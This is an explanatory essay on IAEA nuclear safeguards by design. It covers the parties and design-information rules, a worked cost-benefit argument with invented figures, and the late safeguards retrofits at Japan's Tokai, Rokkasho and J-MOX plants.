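# Safeguards by design: who pays, who gains and why nuclear vendors have been slow to adopt it

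## What safeguards by design is and who takes part in it

Safeguards by design is the practice of planning for international nuclear inspection while a nuclear plant is still being designed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, check that uranium and plutonium in civilian plants do not end up in weapons. They use cameras, seals, measuring instruments and extensive bookkeeping. The designers can leave room for the equipment from the start, or the owner can make room later. The practice is voluntary, but the IAEA, the US government and others encourage reactor companies to adopt it and present it as good for business.

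### Safeguards, safety and security

In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines safeguards as the technical means by which it verifies that States are keeping the undertakings in their agreements with it. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model text for most of those agreements. It gives safeguards two aims. The first is the timely detection of "diversion", the taking of nuclear material out of peaceful use to make weapons or for purposes unknown. The second is deterrence, since a government that expects inspectors to catch it early has less reason to try. How quickly inspectors need to detect diversion depends on the material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. It estimates that a State with all the right facilities ready could turn the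 plutonium in spent reactor fuel into metal bomb parts in one to three months.

Nuclear engineers distinguish safeguards from safety, which concerns accidents, and from security, which concerns theft and sabotage. The pond where a power reactor stores its spent fuel has all three. For safety, the operator keeps the hot, intensely radioactive fuel under a deep layer of water that cools it and shields the workers. For security, fences, guards and locked doors keep out thieves and saboteurs. The safeguards are a camera above the water that records for the IAEA and a seal that would show whether someone had opened a fuel channel.

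Safeguards differ from safety and security mainly in the threat they address. Guards protect the fuel pond against outsiders or a malicious employee. Safeguards exist because the State itself might take the fuel with the operator's help, and guards would be no use against that. The IAEA plans for concealment methods that make sense only on that assumption: swapping fuel assemblies for dummies, falsifying records, or borrowing assemblies from another plant while inspectors are on site.

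Security by design means planning protection against theft and sabotage into a plant from the beginning. It is a separate practice from safeguards by design, and evidence about how it has fared does not automatically apply to safeguards.

### Which States must accept inspection

Whether a given reactor will ever come under safeguards depends mostly on where it stands. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon States: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party to the treaty must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under such an agreement the State accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, anywhere under its control. Size and technology make no difference. As Traci Newton, a safeguards analyst at the IAEA, told Whitlock,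 in *Safeguards by Design* (2022), every reactor in such a State needs safeguards, small modular ones included. (A small modular reactor is one that a factory can build largely complete and ship to its site.)

The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon States to accept safeguards, but each has made a "voluntary offer agreement", under which it gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. According to the IAEA, the five States made these offers partly to ease concerns that inspection would put other States' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. States without a comprehensive agreement can also have a narrower one that covers only the plants, equipment or material it names.

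The same reactor design can run for decades in Ohio without an IAEA camera but need a full set of cameras and seals in Indonesia. This matters because many small modular reactors are under development in nuclear-weapon States while the likely buyers are elsewhere, as *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors* (Mayhew, 2024) points out.

### The parties and the path of design information

The four parties involved are the vendor, the operator, the State authority and the IAEA. The vendor designs and sells the reactor. The operator owns or runs the finished plant, keeps its nuclear material accounts and lets the inspectors in. The State authority is the national body that accounts for nuclear material across the country and deals with the IAEA on the operator's behalf. In the European Union, a regional body, Euratom, does much of this work.

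The safeguards agreement binds only the State and the IAEA, and the vendor has no formal channel of its own to the inspectors. If the vendor and operator are in different countries, each may answer to a different State authority during design. Once the buyer has chosen a site, the host country's authority becomes the IAEA's official contact.

What the IAEA needs from all of them, before it can plan anything, is design information: a description of the facility and of how nuclear material moves through it. The drawings start with the vendor. The operator gathers the necessary details and the State authority submits them on a standard form, the design information questionnaire, of which the IAEA keeps a version for each type of facility. Under the model agreement the State must describe

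- the plant's purpose, capacity and location
- the general layout, with the form, position and flow of nuclear material
- the features that bear on accounting, containment and surveillance
- the procedures for measuring material and taking stock of it.

IAEA staff first check that the answers are complete, then use them to decide where to count material, where to put cameras and seals, and what records the operator must keep. They also check the answers against the building. At a reactor under construction, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* (2014), inspectors may photograph the wooden or steel forms before the builders pour the concrete, and later walk through with detailed plans looking for anything the drawings leave out.

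The outcome goes into a facility attachment, which sets out how safeguards will work at that plant. The attachment is part of the "subsidiary arrangements", in which the State and the IAEA settle the practical details of their safeguards agreement. Once it is in place, inspectors on routine visits may go only to the strategic points it lists and to the plant's records. If the operator later plans a change that matters for safeguards, the State must send an updated questionnaire.

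An informal process can start much sooner than this formal one. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that handles nonproliferation, offers to review a vendor's design at the concept stage, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and to point out likely problems for inspectors. The NNSA's *International Nuclear Safeguards* describes the next stage, in which its staff and the vendor together familiarise the IAEA with the design. The State where the plant will be built still makes the official submission later.

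### When the information is due

Under the 1972 model agreement, states were to send design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material entered a new plant, with the date to be fixed in subsidiary arrangements. For two decades those arrangements set it at 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. By then a reactor's walls are up and its cables are in, so any change the inspectors ask for means cutting into a nearly finished building.

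In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member States that oversees its work, approved an earlier deadline. The rule carries the name "modified Code 3.1", after its place in the subsidiary arrangements, and the IAEA put it into effect through exchanges of letters with individual States. In the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), the template for these documents, the timetable for a new facility runs like this:

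1. The State sends preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the plant or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first.
2. It sends further details as the design develops.
3. It sends a completed questionnaire, based on preliminary construction plans, at least 180 days before construction starts.
4. It sends another, based on the plant as built, at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives.

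The old deadline remains as the last of the four steps. All four are duties of the State, and they begin with a decision to build a particular plant.

### What safeguards by design adds

Safeguards by design leaves these duties unchanged. The IAEA defines it, in a passage Mayhew reproduces in full, as integrating safeguards considerations into the design process of a new or modified facility, at any point from initial planning to decommissioning. The goal is to deal with problems of efficiency and effectiveness early. Under this definition, the process is voluntary, does not replace the State's duty to provide design information, and creates no new safeguards requirements. Jeremy Whitlock of the IAEA writes in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (2024) that the practice "simply shifts the discussion earlier in the design process".

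The IAEA calls safeguards by design "at its core a dialogue, not a set of specifications". Vendors have no complete checklist because the IAEA fits its approach to each State, taking account of that State's other nuclear activities, so two identical reactors in different countries may be treated differently. But a designer can know in general terms what inspectors will want, and most of it is mundane.

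Safeguards equipment needs dedicated space, an uninterruptible power supply and a data transmission line. The IAEA often specifies its exact equipment only late in the design. The designer can still provide this infrastructure, leaving some slack because instruments change size over the life of a plant. Early planning also makes it easier to agree on joint-use equipment, which the IAEA shares with the operator or the State authority.

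A penetration is an opening through a wall, such as for a pipe or cable. A camera inside the reactor building needs a cable, which has to pass through very thick concrete. The hole is a minor detail if it is included in the design drawings. Whitlock adds that wall brackets, conduits, instrument cabinets and places to attach seals are also easy to include. But the IAEA prefers as few penetrations as possible in the containment and the pool building, because fuel could leave through some of them and inspectors would have to seal or watch those.

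A designer can know from the first day that a camera will need light and a clear view of the fuel, even though nobody can fix its exact position until the layout is settled. In some plants, equipment blocks the view, so the IAEA has to install several cameras instead of one.

The plant's design has to let people reach safeguards instruments to maintain them, preferably without a large radiation dose. It also has to let inspectors get close enough to pipes and structures to compare them with the drawings. Each fuel assembly should carry a unique number that inspectors can read easily. Labels on safeguards equipment should be in English as well as in the operator's language.

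**Clear accounting boundaries.** Inspectors divide a plant into "material balance areas", zones for which they can establish how much nuclear material enters, leaves and is present. Light water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, are fairly easy because their fuel comes in discrete assemblies that inspectors can count. In the IAEA's simplified layout, the whole plant is a single material balance area. Inspectors take stock in the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pond, and they track fuel as it arrives at the plant, enters the core, moves from the core to the pond and leaves the plant. If a design gives fuel other ways to move, each one needs its own measurement or seal.

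Some designs need more than brackets and cables for safeguards equipment. The Canadian CANDU reactor is refuelled while it runs, so there is no refuelling shutdown when inspectors could look into an open core, and they cannot reach the fuel in person until it arrives in the spent fuel bay. From the late 1970s, with Canadian research support, developers produced monitors that register fuel as it leaves the core and counters that tally the bundles on their way to the bay. These became part of the standard CANDU design, and Whitlock counts them among the early examples of safeguards by design, from well before the IAEA began promoting the practice more actively in the mid-2000s.

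Customers and regulators, as well as vendors, can raise the subject of safeguards. On its topic page, the IAEA asks customers to include safeguards in their procurement and regulators to include them in pre-licensing reviews. Whitlock describes how this might work in procurement. An operator seeking dry storage for its spent fuel includes safeguards in the bid specification. A supplier discusses them with the operator, then with the State authority and the IAEA, and wins the contract with a container that inspectors can seal and check quickly.

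### The cost-saving argument

Because the practice is voluntary, its supporters have to persuade vendors to adopt it, and they rely mainly on financial arguments. The NNSA tells American vendors that early attention to safeguards can spare them "costly and time-consuming retrofits" and reduce the burden on their future customers. A retrofit here is any change made to fit safeguards in after the design is fixed or the plant is built. The IAEA suggests that a design that accommodates safeguards will probably appeal more to buyers in States where safeguards are obligatory.

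Set out in full, with the steps that such appeals usually leave unspoken, the cost-saving argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Building safeguards in early costs less than a retrofit.
2. The design will in fact come under safeguards.
3. The party that fixes the design gets the saving.
4. The requirements are known in time.
5. Design information can be shared safely.

So vendors will adopt safeguards by design without anyone forcing them to.

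## Why building safeguards in early should cost less

Premise 1 is that planning for safeguards across a whole plant costs less than adding them later. A hole for a camera cable is a minor detail on the drawings, but once the concrete has set, it requires a drilling crew, a check that the wall is still strong enough, corrected drawings and perhaps the safety regulator's approval. The saving is hard to dispute for one cable, but for a whole plant it depends on how much the late changes would cost and how likely anyone is to ask for them.

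### What conceptual design fixes

Engineers design a large project in stages before construction starts. In conceptual design they choose the process and rough layout, in preliminary design they settle the layout and infrastructure, and in final design they produce the drawings builders work from.

Advocates of safeguards by design often cite a rule of thumb that conceptual design accounts for little of a system's life-cycle cost (the total from design to decommissioning) but commits most of it. *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities* (Bjornard, Bari and colleagues, 2009) puts these shares at about 8% and 70 to 80%. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Bean and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar curve from a US Energy Department guide, with about 70% committed by the end of conceptual design. Both papers came from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research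 centre.

A committed cost is one that earlier decisions have determined but nobody has paid yet. Suppose a plant will cost $10 billion over its life. By the rule of thumb, the owner has spent about $800 million when conceptual design ends, but the choices of coolant, reactor size and main buildings have already committed $7 billion to $8 billion of the total. The engineers can still change the design, but each change throws away finished work.

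These percentages describe whole projects, so they do not show how much early work on safeguards would save. The curve would look the same for a plant that never came under safeguards, and fire protection specialists could cite it just as well to get their own needs considered first. A committed cost is also not necessarily avoidable. If one coolant commits the owner to $2 billion, the alternative might commit the owner to $2.1 billion. And most safeguards provisions, such as cable ducts, are tiny compared with the decisions that shape the curve, such as the choice of reactor.

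The curve is better evidence about timing. *Institutionalizing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Alexander and colleagues, 2009) concludes that the chance to influence the choice of process and the plant layout largely ends with conceptual design. Some safeguards features depend on those choices, such as the route fuel takes out of the core or whether one camera can see the whole fuel pond. According to the 2010 report by Bjornard and colleagues, designers have until the end of preliminary design to learn what space, power, data lines and cable openings the safeguards equipment will need. A vendor that ignores safeguards during conceptual design can therefore still avoid most of the drilling, but it may be stuck with a layout that needs three cameras instead of one.

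### Design effort, equipment, rework and delay

Early planning affects four kinds of cost, and it raises some of them.

Design effort is the time that engineers, the State authority and the IAEA spend working out what a plant will need. Whitlock (2024) concedes that safeguards by design can take significant State resources, but weighs this against the later burdens it avoids. The effort is modest for an ordinary light water reactor, because inspectors have decades of practice with the type. It is greater for a molten salt reactor, where the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid and there are no fuel assemblies to count. Kim (2017), in *Safeguards-by-design for advanced nuclear systems*, quotes IAEA guidance that most of the instruments such a reactor would need do not exist yet, and that developing them will take significant research. A vendor of a molten salt reactor who starts early therefore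 has to do much more than leave space to mount instruments.

The next costs are for cameras, seals, detectors and cabinets, and for the rooms and power supplies they need. If the plant comes under safeguards, somebody has to buy most of this whether the planning happens early or late, so the price of a camera is not part of the saving. Early planning changes the price of the space, and sometimes the number of instruments. If the plant never comes under safeguards, money spent on early provisions such as an extra cable duct is wasted.

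The cost of rework includes cutting concrete and rerouting cables, as well as revising drawings and repeating safety analysis. Bjornard and colleagues wrote in 2009 that projects had historically left safeguards until late in design and construction, and that the resulting retrofits added cost and disrupted schedules and operations.

A delay to start-up can cost far more than the rework that causes it. Nuclear plants are expensive to build and fairly cheap to run, so a finished plant standing idle has already used most of its investors' money and earns nothing. Roberts notes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that unpredictable construction delays reduce the return to equity investors. For a plant with $3 billion of debt at 7% (both invented figures), interest comes to about $575,000 a day. A retrofit that delayed start-up by seven weeks would therefore add roughly $28 million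 in interest, before counting the work itself or lost electricity sales.

A delay only costs this much, though, if the safeguards work holds up the rest of the project. Large nuclear projects often run late for other reasons, and a crew can install a camera while the turbine contractor catches up. The delay caused by safeguards is only the extra time they add to the whole project, which may be zero.

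### Paying for design or paying for inspections

Some design features save money by making inspection easier rather than by avoiding rework. They add to construction costs but reduce costs every year afterwards. The 2010 report by Bjornard and colleagues recommends life-cycle cost analysis for these choices. The designer compares the capital cost of a feature with what it would save on inspections, sampling, record-keeping, equipment maintenance and stocktaking over a plant life of about 50 years.

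The potential savings depend on the type of plant. According to the same report, inspectors may visit a facility that handles plutonium or highly enriched uranium as often as monthly, and power reactors quarterly or annually. At a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk, workers may have to slow or stop production and clean out process lines so that inspectors can measure the material. A layout that shortens this interruption could earn back its cost quickly. At a power reactor, the operator can do the main stocktaking during a refuelling shutdown that would happen anyway, so there is less to save.

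Kim also expects inspections of very small reactors in remote places to cost disproportionately more than inspections of large, central ones. Inspectors have to fly to an Arctic site however small its reactor is. This strengthens the case for building in instruments that work unattended and send their data to Vienna.

Joint-use equipment could also save money, provided that the IAEA can confirm the data are genuine and reach its own conclusions. Meeting those conditions takes early negotiation and sometimes extra hardware. Bjornard and colleagues argued in a 2009 paper that a plant designed for easy accounting of nuclear material also gives its operator better process control, and affects throughput less than a separate layer of instruments added later.

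Some of the savings go to the IAEA, so comparing design and inspection costs works only if the owner includes the IAEA's costs. Bjornard and colleagues found in 2010 that owners had no motive to do so. An owner who leaves them out will reject features that would be worthwhile overall.

### When early work pays

All this reduces to a short test. Early integration pays if

E < p × (R + D) / (1 + r)^t

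where E is the cost of the early work, R the cost of the retrofit it would prevent, and D the cost of the delay that the retrofit would cause. The probability that the plant will need safeguards is p. The last part discounts the future: r is the yearly return that the money could earn elsewhere, and t is the number of years until the retrofit would happen. R and D count only the extra cost of acting late, so equipment that the plant would need in any case stays out of both. The formula adds up costs and savings for everyone involved, without asking who receives them.

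In this invented example of the test, the early work costs $2 million, the retrofit $10 million and the delay $30 million. The vendor thinks there is a 30% chance that a plant of this design will need safeguards. The retrofit would come in eight years, and the discount rate is 8%.

1. The late cost, if it arises, is $10 million + $30 million = $40 million.
2. Multiplying by the 30% chance gives an expected cost of $12 million.
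3. At 8% a year, money grows by a factor of about 1.85 in eight years, so $12 million then is worth about $6.5 million now.
4. The early work costs $2 million, so it pays, with about $4.5 million to spare.

With the same figures, the early work breaks even at a probability of about 9%. But if the retrofit fits into the normal schedule without causing delays, the expected saving drops to $1.6 million, less than the early work costs, and the break-even probability rises to 37%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

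| Change to the invented example | Expected saving today | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5 million | 9% |
| No delay to start-up | $1.6 million | 37% |
| Discount rate of 15% | $3.9 million | 15% |
| Early work costs $10 million | $6.5 million | 46% |

Much of the case rests on the cost of delay, but even a short delay is enough. At a 30% chance of safeguards, the early work breaks even once the delay costs about $2.3 million, which is a few days of interest on the $3 billion plant above. The IAEA often specifies its equipment late, so some rework may happen anyway. With the original figures, the early work still saves money as long as it prevents about a third of the late cost.

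The $10 million row better fits a vendor with an unusual reactor, whose early work includes developing new instruments. That vendor needs to be almost 50% sure that its plants will come under safeguards. Its late costs would probably be higher too, because an IAEA that has no method for a reactor type cannot simply add a camera at the end. Bjornard and colleagues expected in 2009 that innovative designs would benefit most from early safeguards planning. That may be right, but both sides of the formula are also hardest to estimate for such designs.

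For a plant already sold to a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the probability that safeguards will be required is effectively 100%. Early work then costs less even without any delay, at $2 million against $5.4 million. The need is uncertain earlier, when the vendor has a concept but no buyer. No authority is asking for anything at that point, and Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues note in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design* that the vendor has no legal duty of its own.

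The test leaves out the yearly savings on inspections, which add up to a large sum over the life of a plant but are worth much less once discounted. Suppose a layout that is easier to inspect saves $100,000 a year for 50 years from the eighth year on, another invented figure. The undiscounted total is $5 million. Discounted at 8%, and with only a 30% chance that inspectors ever come, the savings are worth about $200,000 today. Unless inspections are frequent or disruptive, most of the financial benefit for a reactor will come from avoiding retrofits and delays.

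### What the published figures cover

Measuring the saving directly would require two similar plants, one with early safeguards planning and one without, and owners willing to share their cost records. Such measurements are scarce. In 2009, Bjornard and colleagues, who were trying to make safeguards by design a global standard, wrote that "compelling evidence of its value" did not exist, and recommended demonstration projects to produce some. At the US government's request, Seward, Wood and colleagues studied the economics for power reactors in *Evaluation of a Business Case for Safeguards by Design* (2012). They noted that many papers had accepted the practice as beneficial, but that it was still necessary to assess whether designers had an incentive to adopt it. With few measured savings to cite, supporters tend to point to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where Kim describes a "ballooning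 cost" of safeguards.

Published estimates of safeguards costs as a share of a plant's total cost are also hard to find, and the available numbers usually measure something else. When the United Kingdom was preparing to leave Euratom, the UK government (2018) estimated the cost of replacing Euratom's safeguards with an equivalent national system. Its best estimate was £12.7 million for the transition and £9.1 million a year after that, or £56 million in present value over ten years. These figures cover the whole national system and don't show the share for any one plant.

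Cost figures exist for security, which costs operators far more than safeguards. *Risk-Informed Physical Security*, a page from ENERCON, an engineering firm that sells services to nuclear plants, puts site security at around 20% of a plant's operating budget. *Security by Design Economics Analysis for Advanced Reactors and Small Modular Reactors* (Middleton, Reyes and colleagues, 2021) reports that labour makes up more than 60% of physical security costs at US plants. If both figures hold, security staff alone take up about 12% of the operating budget. Safeguards have no comparable cost, because the IAEA does not require operators to keep armed guards on shift day and night. Applying security's share of the budget to safeguards would therefore greatly overstate what safeguards by design could save.

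The security researchers also show why hard numbers are rare. Middleton and colleagues had cost data from an industry group but could publish only percentages, because the dollar figures were proprietary. Their worked example uses a hypothetical reactor with hypothetical costs. They apply a version of the test above, discarding every design that fails the minimum security requirement and then choosing the remaining design with the highest net present value (future income minus costs, discounted to today).

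Nelson, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Security by Design Business Case Development*, hypothesize that a vendor who skips security during design builds up a cost that someone pays later "with interest". They leave it to individual plants to demonstrate the benefit of early security work with their own proprietary data. In a later report, *Driving Economics and Reducing Risks*, the same team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory is more confident, and argues that even a modest early investment can bring large returns by preventing retrofits and regulatory delay.

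### A designed-in strategy that needed more guards

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does security engineering for the US government, have tested what seemed an obvious way to save money. Because guards are expensive, a small reactor might keep fewer of them on site and rely on armed responders who drive in when the alarm goes off. The building would delay attackers until the responders arrived. That requires thick walls and obstacles in the right places, so the designers have to plan for it from the start.

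*Security-by-Design* (Evans and McCullough, 2025) describes Sandia's 2021 attempt to design security into a computer model of a small light water reactor. The designers used reinforced concrete, stairwell traps, fog machines and dispensers that make the floor slippery to delay attackers for at least 30 minutes. The plant met the required level of protection, but the strategy saved no money. The barriers were costly, and the plant needed more responders than it would have with an on-site force, because attackers could have taken up good positions inside and be shooting at the off-site responders when they arrived. The design called for 10 armed responders at any moment and, once shifts and holidays were covered, 76 security staff in all.

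Evans and McCullough then took the same reactor and kept the responders on site. They moved the office buildings outside the protected area, because attackers could hide behind them, and added a floor at the top of the reactor building for the guards. Over two days, specialists played out attacks on the model. On the first day the defenders fired from armoured enclosures at the corners of the building. They stopped five attackers but lost to eight, who pinned down the enclosures with gunfire and blew a hole in the wall. The team replaced the enclosures with smaller gun ports that were spread along the outer walls and also covered the rooms inside. On the second day the defenders beat all eight attackers.

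The new version needed four armed responders at any moment and 48 security staff in total. The gun ports also cost over $8 million less than the enclosures, a saving larger than the final design's total security technology cost of $6.7 million. The technology for the off-site strategy cost slightly less, at $6.0 million, but that excludes its concrete barriers. Assuming each member of the security staff costs $100,000 a year, employing 28 fewer people would make up the $0.7 million difference in about three months.

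The prices behind these results are hypothetical and exclude installation, maintenance and testing. The 2021 team did not test whether the off-site strategy could work with fewer than 10 responders, so 10 may be too many. The results also concern security, where wages are the main cost. Even so, the off-site strategy is a fair warning about premise 1. Its designers did everything that advocates of early integration recommend, yet their design would have committed the owner to an expensive building and a larger workforce for decades. In terms of the formula, the early cost was high and the later saving was negative.

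The redesign also supports the premise, since the team made an $8 million correction from one day to the next, on a model. If someone had discovered the weakness of the corner enclosures after construction, the owner would have paid for them and then for their replacement. Early work saves money when it includes this kind of testing, and when the features designers fix in concrete are cheap or very likely to be right. By that standard, a spare cable duct is a much safer choice than a building shaped around one inspection method, especially while the IAEA has not chosen its method for the plant.

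## What happened at plants where safeguards came late

The best-documented late changes for safeguards happened at two Japanese reprocessing plants, Tokai and Rokkasho. A reprocessing plant cuts up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the uranium and plutonium. Once the fuel is dissolved, inspectors can no longer count fuel assemblies and have to work out how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes. Many of these are inside concrete cells that nobody can enter while the plant runs.

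The fullest account is *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It is good evidence of what went wrong and why, but it describes costs only in phrases such as "at great cost and time", so it gives no dollar value for the retrofit cost R in the test above.

### Tokai

The Tokai plant started up in 1978 and could process about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA had little or no say in its early design. The old 180-day deadline still applied, so any equipment the IAEA recommended had to go into a finished building. The United States organised a programme of experiments to help, but according to Ehinger and Johnson the early retrofits were unusable or inadequate.

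In 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan that listed 28 needs. Eight years later it consolidated the remaining work into 11 tasks. One of the needs was an unattended sampling system, which would take samples that inspectors could trust without watching the equipment. Fitting one at Tokai was judged too intrusive and expensive.

That decision avoided a retrofit bill, but it left inspectors with more work than they would have had with unattended sampling. Whenever the plant ran, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts, with more for the monthly stocktaking. Tokai's waste created a similar burden. The IAEA had urged the operator to set the leftover metal fuel cladding in cement, so that nobody could practically recover the plutonium in it and safeguards on it could end. The operator did not, and the waste stayed under safeguards.

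Earlier planning would not have prevented every retrofit at Tokai. The plant's original instruments could not send data to a computer because that technology was not available when the plant was built, so the operator had to install new measuring systems as they became available. Designers who had talked to the IAEA in the early 1970s could still have left room for data cables, which Ehinger and Johnson call "nearly impossible" to install in a finished plant.

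### What had to change at Rokkasho

In the 1980s Japan decided to build a much larger plant at Rokkasho, in the north of the country, with a capacity of 800 tonnes a year. This time planning for safeguards began early, with the IAEA starting work on the project in 1987, six years before construction. From 1988 to 1992 more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met in a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), largely at Japan's expense, to work out how to inspect a plant of that size. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), supplied preliminary design information at a very early stage. Despite this early planning, expensive late changes followed.

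The most physical of them was in the input accountability tank, where the operator makes the first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel. Instruments blow air through thin "dip tubes" in the liquid and measure the pressure, which rises with the liquid's depth. Sheaths around the tubes held them steady during mixing. In test runs before any spent fuel entered the plant, engineers discovered that air collecting under the sheaths was making the readings wrong. The IAEA asked for a change, and JNFL had to cut the sheaths away.

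It is debatable whether this problem resulted from late safeguards. JNFL needed correct readings from the tank for its own accounts, so the sheaths would have been a mistake even without inspections. The Japanese side had also first built an exact copy of the tank at a demonstration site, as a careful designer should, but this did not reveal the flaw.

Authentication is a clearer case. The LASCAR experts recommended that inspectors share the operator's instruments where they could, to save money and space. But the IAEA can rely on a shared instrument only if it can show that the data came from that instrument and that nobody altered them on the way. Most systems at Rokkasho were designed with little or no provision for this, and adding it significantly raised their total cost. Ehinger and Johnson think early consultation and proper tests of how someone might tamper with the equipment would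 have avoided the extra cost.

The sampling system at Rokkasho gives an idea of the work involved. The operator's machinery draws samples from tanks and sends them in small jugs through pneumatic tubes at 20 metres per second. To use the system, the IAEA needed proof that each jug had been to the right tank and that nobody had swapped it on the way back, so it installed its own detectors along the tubes to track the jugs and time their flights.

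The IAEA gave up on sharing another system, which measures plutonium in drums of waste, because it could not justify the cost of authentication. Inspectors instead check a random selection of drums with a portable gamma-ray detector, which takes about 15 minutes per drum. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* now warns designers that equipment bought without these features can become much more expensive, or impossible for the IAEA to use.

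The early advice was partly to blame, because the LASCAR forum underestimated the cost and technical difficulty of some of its own recommendations. In hindsight, Ehinger and Johnson suggest that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the measuring equipment, and they recommend separate systems for each party wherever there is room. Joint-use equipment may therefore save less than expected, even when the parties agree on it early.

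Software caused the last of the expensive changes at Rokkasho. Inspectors needed a computer system to combine the signals from all the instruments and compare them with the operator's declarations, but the IAEA started work on it "much too late". By then the declarations needed a different format and the data needed new transmission procedures. Of the late changes at the plant, this is the one an earlier start would most clearly have prevented, because it required neither a new invention nor a different building.

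One shortcoming remained. The automated sampling system can sample only a few tanks at a time, so inspectors could not collect enough samples at the monthly stocktaking. The IAEA switched to smaller checks about every ten days. As at Tokai, this means more inspection work for as long as the plant runs.

### The size of the job and who shared it

Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems for safeguards and about 70 camera systems. One measuring system has 142 neutron detectors, mounted on the sealed cabinets where the plant turns plutonium solution into powder. Another monitors the level and density of liquid in 80 tanks and other vessels.

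Much of this equipment would have been necessary however well the parties had planned. Under the provisional operating plan that JNFL (2026) published in January, the plant should recover 3.2 tonnes of plutonium in fiscal 2030, while still running at half capacity. That is 400 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, so an error of 0.25 per cent in measuring the year's output would equal that amount. The IAEA knew from the start that measurement alone could not reliably detect a loss of that size, so it added monitoring throughout the plant to confirm that JNFL was running it as declared. Rokkasho's remote location was another reason to use instruments rather than resident inspectors.

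The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the funding of the safeguards project, and other governments supplied development work, equipment and experts. Besides paying for its share of the instruments, JNFL built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator to learn how to estimate the material inside them, and lent an expert to the IAEA in Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the parties at future plants also share the cost, with the operator paying the largest share.

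### Why early information was not enough

The IAEA had preliminary drawings of Rokkasho years in advance, so the plant avoided the problem that advocates of safeguards by design complain about most. Ehinger and Johnson say the drawings did not help more because JNFL's contracts made design changes very difficult, and because the IAEA could not yet state its requirements and was unclear about its overall approach to the plant. They regard some of this uncertainty as normal, since the IAEA's only models were Tokai and a German plant that processed about 30 tonnes a year.

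JNFL could hardly have solved the second problem by itself. A designer can hand over drawings on the first day and still have to retrofit if the inspectors take ten years to decide what they want. The IAEA therefore has to start settling its method early too, and contracts must allow for the method it chooses. The IAEA's Rokkasho project had five heads between 1991 and 2006, which cannot have helped keep a long negotiation on course.

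This weakens premise 1 but does not refute it. In the previous section's invented example, early work paid for itself if it prevented about a third of the late cost. Rokkasho shows that early work can prevent well below 100% of that cost even when information comes early, but no one has published the actual share.

### The delay at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant is still unfinished, though late safeguards do not necessarily explain its delays. Construction began in 1993, and in August 2024 JNFL postponed completion for the 27th time, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. The governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant is located, has said that it "will definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over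 N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), although the national government says the date remains unchanged. The repeated postponements have made it unclear how Japan will carry out its policy of reprocessing and reusing spent fuel, as nuclear-news reported in *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

The latest postponement was unrelated to safeguards. Japan's nuclear safety regulator had raised serious issues, and its review of how JNFL had modelled the ground for earthquake resistance was one major reason for the slow progress. The time taken by the sheaths and the software can't be separated from this much longer delay, so Rokkasho gives no value for D, the cost of delay caused by a retrofit, which accounted for most of the result in the invented example.

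### J-MOX, planned with Rokkasho in mind

Next to Rokkasho, JNFL is building J-MOX, a plant that will turn Rokkasho's plutonium powder into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium for ordinary reactors. The same operator and inspectors had a chance to do better there. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes how they went about it. Its authors work for the IAEA, the Japanese safeguards authority and JNFL, so this is the participants' own account.

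The IAEA set up a project in 2005, as soon as it received the first design information, and drafted its safeguards approach in 2006. Early that year the three parties formed a joint technical committee. For every piece of shared equipment and software, the committee reviews and approves the requirements, then the design, then the test plans and results, before work moves to the next stage. This is meant to catch missing features, such as authentication, before anyone buys the equipment. The plant will have more than 20 unattended systems for measuring nuclear material and more than 50 cameras. Since 2023 the engineers have also met by video every two weeks, and JNFL has led virtual tours of a 3D model so they can agree where to put equipment before the rooms are built.

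J-MOX also shows how early work can become outdated when a project is delayed. Construction began in October 2010, and JNFL planned to finish in 2012. Work stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and resumed on the main building only in September 2022. World Nuclear News later reported in *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* that JNFL had moved its completion target to fiscal 2027. JNFL does not expect to produce fuel until fiscal 2030.

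The cost estimates for the safeguards project had assumed a start in 2012, so the IAEA had to redo them to include a decade of inflation. It was also revising the 2006 approach to match its current objectives for Japan. Each further delay means paying the project's staff for longer. Equipment that has already shipped needs proper storage, and it and its software may be out of date before the plant opens. Cameras are less of a concern because the IAEA can use them elsewhere.

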